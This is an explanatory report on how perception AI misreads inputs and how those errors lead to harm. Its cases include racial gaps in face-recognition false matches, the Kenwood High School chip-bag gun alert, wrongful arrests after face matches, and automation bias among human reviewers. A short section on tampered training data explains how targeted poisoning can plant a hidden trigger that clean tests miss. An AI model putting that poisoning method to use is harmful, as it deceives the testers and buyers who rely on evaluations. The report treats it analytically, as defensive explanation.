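An average can also hide large differences between groups of people, and the figures for face matching are unusually detailed. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on a national database of about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec software used in those searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and about 180,000 custody images divided roughly equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

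When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. An ordinary accuracy test might include only these searches, but the laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, where any match is false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
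| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. Race alone doesn't explain this, because the rate for Black men was also low. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a racial gap in correct ones. The software then found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people.

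Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained about getting fewer leads, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with possible matches from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept more than nine in ten correct matches. This suggests that real police images score much lower than the volunteers' good-quality photographs, that many of the lost leads were false, or both. Telling which would require records of how the leads turned out.

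The software was also old. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement that could run without significant differences between groups. But in November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches in the United States by March 2026.

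The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from many developers. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches with 858,098 photographs against a gallery of 727,975. NIST highlights one result in which the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and another in which it was about 19 times higher for West African women. Elsewhere in the table, the rate stayed within three times that of Eastern European women, so gaps this large are not inevitable.

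Part of each gap depends on who is in the gallery, because more similar-looking people mean more chances of a false match. But the gallery contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which could explain only a small part of a 200-fold difference. It contained fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the gallery's makeup can't explain why West African women had a higher false match rate.

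According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives come mainly from similar-looking faces and occur even in excellent photographs. If the training data include too few people from a group, the similarity scores for different people in that group can be too high. A face search system usually applies the same threshold to everybody, so that group gets more false positives. False negatives depend more on problems with the photography, such as poor lighting for dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall person.

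Breaking accuracy down by group can reveal these differences if the test is large enough. In the London test of live face recognition, only three volunteers, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, triggered false alerts at a threshold of 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at that threshold, but three alerts are too few to show that the groups have equal rates. At 50 and below, the difference was significant. By the laboratory's criteria, the software was equitable at 55 but not at the lower thresholds, so certifying a model as fair at one setting doesn't show that it is fair at others.

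### Scores that overstate confidence

A model can label most cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores don't match how often it is right. Suppose two classifiers each label 90 out of 100 photographs correctly, but one gives every answer a score of 0.90 and the other gives every answer 0.99. Anyone relying on the second classifier's scores would expect only one of its ten mistakes.

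Ordinary training can push scores towards such extremes. When the network already labels a photograph correctly, raising the score for that label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty described earlier from about 0.11 to 0.01. A network flexible enough to fit nearly all its training labels can keep lowering its penalty this way, even if it becomes no more likely to be right about new photographs.

Developers can soften the scores after training by dividing the last layer's numbers by a constant before applying softmax. Halving the numbers 2, 1 and 0 from the smoke example lowers the score for "smoke" from 0.67 to 0.51. The label is still "smoke", so the correction doesn't affect accuracy. Measuring accuracy therefore cannot show whether a model needs the correction, and developers have to group cases by score and check how often the labels in each group are right.

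A correction that works in one place can fail in another. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against actual pneumonia rates, where a well-calibrated model would have a slope of about one. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. With a slope of 0.047, a 10-point rise in predicted risk corresponds to a rise of only about half a point in actual risk. The networks' AUCs, 0.717 and 0.695, were mediocre but did not reflect how far off the probabilities were, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would not change it.

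Face matchers' similarity scores are not probabilities. NIST notes that some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, while others use 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000.

### Tampered training data

Someone who can add or change training data can also cause misreadings on purpose. Crude tampering, such as scrambling many labels, would lower overall accuracy, and a test on clean data would probably reveal it. Targeted tampering is harder to find because it teaches the model to misread only inputs with a particular feature. If no test case has that feature, the model can score as well as an untampered one.

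Nobody tampered with the horse classifier's data, but it shows how tampering could work. It had learned to treat an irrelevant mark as evidence, and it would have scored well on a test set full of the same marks. An attacker would choose the mark and keep it out of the test set. Since testers can't try every possible feature, it helps to know where the data came from and who could change them. A buyer who receives only a finished model usually doesn't know either.

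### One encoder, many products

Many developers now add a small component to an existing encoder, a network that turns inputs into embeddings, instead of training a whole classifier themselves. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes how encoders can be trained without labels, for example by hiding part of each input and having the network predict it. Adapting the encoder to a new task may then require only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results.

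The same encoder can therefore be used in very different products. Hiring software can embed CVs and a job advertisement and rank the candidates by cosine similarity. A search engine can compare a query with documents in the same way. A moderation tool can run a linear classifier on each post's embedding. In a vision-language model, an image encoder converts a picture into numbers that a language model uses to answer questions about the picture.

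If an encoder gives two inputs the same embedding, no system that relies only on that embedding can tell them apart, however capable it is. For example, if smoke and steam had the same embedding, every classifier using it would give them the same scores, and a language model connected to the encoder would describe them in the same way.

An encoder may also preserve irrelevant information, and the effect then depends on the classifier developers build on it. For example, an embedding might contain two numbers, one for signs of disease and one that is 1 for a particular hospital and 0 for others. If most training cases from that hospital were ill, a classifier might learn to add half the hospital number to the disease number. A healthy patient there with a disease number of 0.3 would score 0.8, while a sick patient elsewhere with a disease number of 0.7 would score 0.7. At a threshold of 0.75,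 the classifier would flag the healthy patient and miss the sick one. Another developer could use the same encoder with balanced data and train a classifier that ignores the hospital number.

Encoders trained without labels can still learn shortcuts. *Model Science* cites work by Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), who found that these encoders can group images by text logos or fine noise patterns. A developer who reuses one may not know this.

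Developers can sometimes remove an unwanted signal with little loss of performance. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment in which Zhang (2026) left a pathology encoder called UNI unchanged and added a step that removed hospital information from its embeddings. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But the review warns that such methods can also remove useful information, because hospitals differ in the severity of their patients' diseases as well as in their scanners.

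Fixing the encoder could help every product that uses it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training raised the robustness index of every pathology encoder tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Most moved towards a score of about 0.9, with only small changes in how well their embeddings separated tissue classes. To benefit, products already in use would each have to adopt the new encoder and usually retrain the classifier on top.

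Published tests can help buyers choose an encoder. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 encoders on three benchmarks and found similar rankings on each (correlation about 0.90). But switching suppliers may not avoid a fault that all the models share. For example, every pathology model in the 2025 test of medical-centre differences strongly encoded the medical centre.

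### When everyone rejects the same person

Shared encoders create a further risk that testing any single product would not reveal. Suppose five employers each use screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five reject the same good candidate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on one embedding and make the same errors, it is 1 in 10. Among a million good candidates, all five employers would reject about 10 people in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Each employer would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases.

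Real products would fall somewhere between these extremes, because employers use different thresholds and classifiers and have different jobs to fill. But even a partly shared fault can cause most of the cases where every product rejects a good candidate. Suppose the encoder causes all five products to reject the same 5% of good candidates, and each product independently rejects enough of the rest to bring its total to 10%. All five would then reject about 5% of good candidates, nearly all because of the encoder, since five independent rejections of the same person are very rare.

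Models can make the same errors even without a shared encoder, because developers use similar data and some inputs are hard for every model. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied groups of deployed models on 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They repeatedly found people whom every available model misclassified. When one model improved, the benefit went mostly to people whom another model already classified correctly. Someone misclassified by one product may therefore be less likely to get a correct result from a competing product than the number of products suggests.

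Embedding-based hiring tools can also make errors that follow demographic lines. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used text embedding models to rank CVs against job descriptions and varied the names on the CVs. The rankings significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. The study was a simulation and did not measure real hiring decisions. But if several employers used such a model, a candidate disadvantaged at one would probably be disadvantaged at the others too.

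To detect this, someone would have to compare results for the same people across several products. An employer can't do that with only its own records, and a vendor might not know which other products use the same encoder. An exemption that let suppliers keep the encoder's identity secret would make the comparison much harder.

### Training embeddings on human judgements

Some researchers try to make encoders group images more as people do. They often collect human judgements by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. For an embedding, the odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. Among the example photographs A, B and C, A and B had the highest cosine similarity, 0.96, so C is the odd one out. If most people chose B instead, further training could move A and C closer together.

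Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) scaled this up in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements, then used it to adjust existing vision foundation models. The adjusted models matched people's similarity judgements and uncertainty more closely. They also generalised better on a range of other tasks and were more robust to distribution shift. This suggests that some misreadings come from how an embedding organises what it has learned, and that developers can correct them without building a new encoder for every use.

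The approach has limits for specialised perception. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that medical networks exploit cues that people can't easily see, as well as visible ones such as skin markings and chest drains. Training on human judgements could discourage a network from using invisible scanner traces, but also from using invisible signs of disease. People may also be less reliable at judging faces from groups they rarely meet, and an encoder trained on their judgements could have the same weakness.

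## How does a misreading become harm when the model takes no action?

A perception-only system harms nobody until a person or another program relies on its output, or on the absence of an alert. The model's error rate and the rarity of its target both affect how often that reliance is misplaced. When the target is rare, a detector can classify almost every case correctly even though nearly all its alerts are wrong.

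### Why alerts about rare events are mostly wrong

Positive predictive value is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. It depends on the detector's sensitivity (s), which is the share of real cases it catches; its false positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless cases that set it off; and the base rate (b), which is the share of all cases examined that are real.

positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

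The top of the fraction counts correct alerts and the bottom counts all alerts.

Imagine a school system with 7,000 cameras, each making 1,000 checks a day for guns, or 2.555 billion checks a year in total. The detector raises one false alert per million checks. One real gun appears each year, in a single check, and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it.

- False alerts: 2.555 billion ÷ 1 million = 2,555 a year, or about seven a day
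- Correct alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a year
- Positive predictive value: 0.9 ÷ 2,555.9 = 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,840

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because only about 1 alert in 2,556 would be correct. Halving the false positive rate instead would help more, but still only about 1 alert in 1,420 would be correct.

With the same false positive rate, a much larger share of alerts from California's wildfire cameras would be correct. At twelve photographs every two minutes, 1,211 cameras take about 3.8 billion photographs a year, so one false alert per million would produce about 3,800 false alerts. The cameras detected 1,668 fires in 2024. Counting one alert per fire, about 30% of alerts would be correct. The false positive rate is invented, so this is not an estimate for the real software, but the comparison shows why a good record in one use is weak evidence about another.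 Both imaginary detectors have the same false positive rate, yet an alert from the wildfire detector is hundreds of times more likely to be correct because fires are much more common than guns in schools.

### What a threshold assumes about harm

Someone has to decide how likely a gun must be before the software raises an alert. Let p be the probability that an object is a gun, C_FP the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of missing a real gun. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it does harm only if there is no gun. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Alerting is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

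p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a gun is 999 times as bad as a false alert, the software should alert whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also scikit-learn's default. A developer who keeps the default has therefore treated the two errors as equally harmful, perhaps without noticing. The rule also requires an actual probability, which a detector's raw score often is not.

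In the imaginary school system, an average of one alert in 2,840 is correct. Sending such alerts is worthwhile only if a missed gun is at least 2,839 times as bad as a false alert. Many parents would accept that tradeoff if a false alert meant that a security guard spent one minute looking at a photograph, but fewer would if it sent armed police to their children. The right threshold for sending an alert therefore depends on what happens afterward, so it changes when a school district adds police to the list of recipients, even if the software stays the same.

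A vendor may know the software's error rates, and a school knows how it will respond to an alert, but each may lack the other's information. The choice should probably belong to someone answerable to the people who bear both kinds of harm, such as an elected school board. The board can't choose sensibly, though, unless the vendor discloses how the software performs.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

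Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023. By spring 2024, the software was running in every school, using more than 7,000 existing cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

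On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating Doritos after football practice.

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued an alert about an object in Allen's hand. The company's monitoring staff had reviewed the alert and forwarded it, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reported. It went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the county police.
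- By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a police department representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours were over, that officer called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

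Police drew their guns on Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

The information changed as people passed it on. At 7:04 it was an image for trained staff to check. By 7:23 it had become a report about a person with a weapon, although those staff had rejected the image 17 minutes earlier. The report was wrong, though officers may still have responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided", as the police said, according to local coverage reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch.

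Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, reported on the incident in November 2025, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, described the findings. The software had reacted to both the chip bag and the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers near hip level. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police who had already cleared the grounds.

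The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the software on, but it could not produce attendance logs. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the same app instead of text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year.

The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it detects moving objects and doesn't use race or gender as inputs. But face matchers don't use race as an input either, and their error rates can still differ greatly between groups, so the lack of those inputs doesn't establish that the software is unbiased. Comparing false alerts across groups of students would be a better test. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

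### What the students allege

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. None of their allegations has yet been proved in court. They allege that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). According to the complaint, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert," after the searches found nothing.

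The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, also alleges in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. According to the complaint, officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, 2026). The inspector general found that procedures existed but had gaps, which supports a narrower criticism. The students want damages and a court order stopping the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

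They also allege that more than 99% of alerts in the county were false. Matthews compared this with the inspector general's findings that Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects required a call to the police.

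But an alert that needs no police response isn't necessarily a misreading. Some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and whether a realistic toy gun counts as a correct detection depends on what the school wants the software to detect. The figures therefore don't establish the software's positive predictive value, but they suggest that anyone who read a score of 90% as a literal probability would be badly misled. If such scores were common among forwarded alerts and well calibrated, far more than 1% of those alerts should have required the police.

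### Which failures belonged to the model?

The evidence is stronger for some of the failures than for others.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The software flagged a harmless object as a possible gun | Model | Inspector general's findings |
| Omnilert's reviewers missed the error | Vendor's check | Students' allegation |
| An enlarged image could hide the cancellation | Alert display | Inspector general's findings |
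| The principal reported a cancelled alert | School procedure | District's timeline and inspector general's findings |
| A cancelled alert could still lead to an armed response | School and police procedures | Inspector general found gaps in school procedures; students also blame the police |

Only the first failure was the model's. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for people to review. This could be an argument for exempting the model and fixing the procedures. Better procedures would have prevented what happened to Allen, since two district officials and a police representative had recognised within two minutes that the alert was false.

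However, the number of wrongful armed responses depends on both the model and the procedures:

wrongful responses = false alerts × chance that a false alert gets through to police

With 2,555 false alerts a year and procedures that stop 999 of every 1,000, the imaginary school system would still have two or three wrongful armed responses a year. Halving the number of false alerts would prevent as many of these responses as halving the chance that a false alert gets through. A district can't tell how good its procedures need to be unless it also knows how many false alerts to expect.

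In 2025, AI software also reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood. The school relocated students, and police found no threat, according to the AI Incident Database entry *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Procedures that keep armed officers from confronting the wrong student can still allow a disruptive response.

### Hempfield and the record of real guns

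A trial can reveal these problems before a school depends on the software. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a CurvePoint detector that looks for concealed weapons by analyzing how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reports that it confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said in November 2026 that the result was "not near 95%". The school switched the detector off and will get a refund. CurvePoint replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed environmental conditions for the unreliable results.

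Even 95% might not have been good enough. If 2,000 students walked in each morning and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would have 100 false alarms before the first lesson. The school relied on its existing walk-through detector during the trial, so the false alarms did relatively little harm. An exemption might encourage a school to skip this kind of testing.

Weapon detectors do find real guns. Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) reports that one district's AI system identified six real firearms. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a student's arrest in January 2025 after an Evolv scanner detected a loaded gun in a backpack. ZeroEyes, which like Omnilert analyses camera footage, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fake ones. Baltimore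 County officials also gave a county councilman examples in which, he said, Omnilert had helped to prevent bad outcomes.

Finding those six firearms may have saved a life. But a count of guns found, like the wildfire cameras' totals, includes only successes, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work in schools or elsewhere.

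The response to an alarm also differs between products. At a walk-through metal detector, the standard response is a second screening to check for a weapon. A false alarm there usually causes a minute's delay and some embarrassment, so a school can tolerate many more of them than if each one risked an armed police response.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

Face searches have led to longer detentions than the one at Kenwood. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail after a false match. She alleges in her lawsuit that North Dakota police treated the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence.

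Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit alleges that officers searched with poor-quality surveillance images and that the software returned "a 93% match", according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but it took Dillon nearly a year to have the arrest removed from his record. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the software, replied that the software's results "are never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause independently. It blamed the officer who decided to arrest him.

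People can easily mistake a match score such as 93% for the probability that police have the right person. Suppose a search compares a picture with photographs of 10 million people, and one in a million innocent people scores above the threshold. The search will return about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and scores above the threshold, there are about eleven candidates, and one picked at random has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, however high their scores.

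A 1 in 11 chance that a search has found the right person may justify asking questions but not making an arrest. If failing to follow up the right person is ten times as bad as wasting an afternoon on the wrong one, following up is justified when the chance is at least 1/11, or about 9%. For arrests, the ratio is reversed if we accept the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 91%. A department that tunes its search to produce leads therefore shouldn't treat the results as identifications.

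Comparing the two photographs again adds less evidence than it seems to. The software picked the candidate out of millions because the faces look alike, so an officer will usually see a resemblance even if the candidate is innocent. Dillon said he argued for 20 minutes with an officer who insisted he was looking at Dillon's mugshot. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as where the person was at the time, is a much better check.

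Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he used location evidence to show that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, a member of the Florence, Kentucky, police department, who denies wrongdoing. On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials, at this stage of the case. Meredith saw good reason to believe the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

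The ruling doesn't decide whether the detective is liable, and other federal courts don't have to follow it. It restricts what officers may do with a match but doesn't restrict the software, which is roughly what supporters of an exemption for perception-only systems would want. But Florence police already had a policy that treated matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint, and Pinellas County says its training taught the same rule. If the complaints are right, officers ignored both. A lawsuit can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest and may deter other wrongful arrests, but it comes after the harm, and only if the person learns that software was involved.

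In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen known US wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' count from March was lower, and the difference may reflect new cases, different criteria or both. Neither total measures how often matches lead to wrongful arrests, which would require knowing how many searches police ran and what happened after each one.

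Face searches can also help police who have a suspect's picture but no name. In laboratory tests with good-quality photographs, the software that British police use matched faces almost perfectly, and forces valued its leads enough to resist a higher threshold. A lead may not solve the crime, but police can keep most of the benefit if they investigate each lead before arresting anyone, since the wrongful arrests came from skipping that step.

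### Missed threats and misplaced attention

At Kenwood and in the face recognition cases, an output triggered a harmful act. A detector can also cause harm by missing something people trusted it to find. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another student before killing himself. Omnilert's gun detection software was running but did not detect the pistol. The company told Undark that the shooter had not brandished it in view of the cameras running gun detection.

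The cameras never showed the gun, so even a better model could not have recognised it. A wildfire detection system would likewise miss a fire in a canyon that no camera overlooks. An injured student has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, alleging that Omnilert did not adequately disclose limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has ruled on those claims. Critics of the school's security measures think metal detectors would probably have caught the gun, but the school had none. It isn't clear whether the school would have installed them if it hadn't had the software.

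In Utica, New York, in 2022, a student carried a hunting knife in a backpack through Evolv's scanners and later, according to police, stabbed a classmate. The district replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors. The Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of overstating how reliably its scanners detect weapons. A 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. A buyer who believes exaggerated claims may go without other protection, which is dangerous even if the model takes no action.

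Perception systems also affect where people look. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Undark, calls weapon detectors "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines" because an alert gives officials a reason to search someone. Such searches can produce misleading statistics. Suppose 5% of students in each of two equally large groups carry something forbidden. If false alerts lead staff to search 100 students from one group and 20 from the other, they will find about five offenders in the first and one in the second. School records would then show five times as many offenders in the first group, although both groups carry forbidden items at the same rate.

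People can also stop checking alerts when too many are false. SecurityInformed quotes a West Virginia school security director as saying that staff in a neighbouring district received so many false positives from an AI gun detector that they eventually ignored its alarms. The remark comes from promotional material for a competing product, so it is weak evidence about that detector. But the reaction is understandable, because a guard in the imaginary school system who dismissed every alert without checking would be right more than 99.9% of the time, though they would miss the real gun.

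A wrong match can also divert attention from the right person. While police pursued Dillon, they were not looking for the man who had approached the child.

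## Does a human check between the model and the act make an exemption safe?

If a person decides what to do, a perception model arguably supplies only information. Dispatchers, doctors and detectives routinely weigh unreliable information. On this view, they can discount a wrong score too, so oversight should concentrate on the person who decides. People may also do things the software can't. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives two reasons for keeping them in identity checks: they can tell when automated matching isn't appropriate, and they can step in when the technology fails.

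The argument that a human check makes an exemption safe is weaker than it seems, because hospitals calibrate thermometers even though thermometers also supply only information. The argument also assumes that people judge about as well after seeing a wrong output as they would have without it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would undermine that assumption, and many experiments have tried to measure this bias.

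### When the machine is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, and these figures don't include unaided readings of the same images, so harder images could account for some of the gap.

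*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions. Experience seems to help, but the groups were too small to show that it fully protects anyone from being misled by the AI.

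A human check is supposed to catch the machine's errors, but people can follow its wrong advice even when the tool helps them on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about a quarter of the time, even though it made participants less accurate on the cases the check is meant to catch.

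Face matching shows the same pattern. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. Seeing the verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but copying every verdict would have raised it to 92.3%, so they overruled more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

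The system was wrong about six of the pairs. On those pairs, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level after they saw the verdict, depending on the time allowed. Participants abandoned a correct answer in 138 of the 774 trials with these pairs. They did so in 33% of trials when their first answer was a guess and in 7% when they had felt definite.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, report a more encouraging result. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. At the strictest setting tested, the volunteers still caught about 80% of the false matches, though they also failed to recognise a third of the genuine ones. The volunteers had good photographs and didn't see the algorithm's verdict, so their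 task was easier than that of police reviewing a blurry image beside a high score.

The volunteers accepted 8.5% of false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest, where the remaining errors involve people who look very alike. Even so, fewer false matches would get past both the system and the reviewers at the strictest setting. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% would pass about 85. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% would pass about two.

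Reviewers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others of comparable accuracy. An agency therefore can't tell how well its human check works without testing it on errors from the model it uses. That testing is difficult if an exemption lets the vendor withhold those errors.

### Explanations, warnings and delays

A plausible explanation of a model's output can make a wrong answer more convincing to the person checking it, so adding explanations may not make the check more reliable. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on physicians and found that they trusted about half of the false AI diagnoses. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, led to the most false diagnoses. The best method, a box around the finding with a written report, still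 led to false diagnoses in 32% of cases and partly false ones in another 20%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

Explanations probably help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. A box around a suspected gun meets that condition if the reviewer can see the object clearly, but a paragraph about why a face matches may not.

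Warning people that an AI can make mistakes has had mixed results. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. In the third experiment, with 243 participants, the AI gave the wrong answer for every sample with 60% dark cells. People working without the AI misjudged 4% of those samples. People using it misjudged 35% if they had not been warned and 32% if they had, a difference that was not significant. The warning had more effect later, when everyone worked without the AI. The error rates were then 24% without the warning, 15% with it and 6% for people who had never used the AI.

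The wording of the AI's accuracy rate may matter too. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling them the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time.

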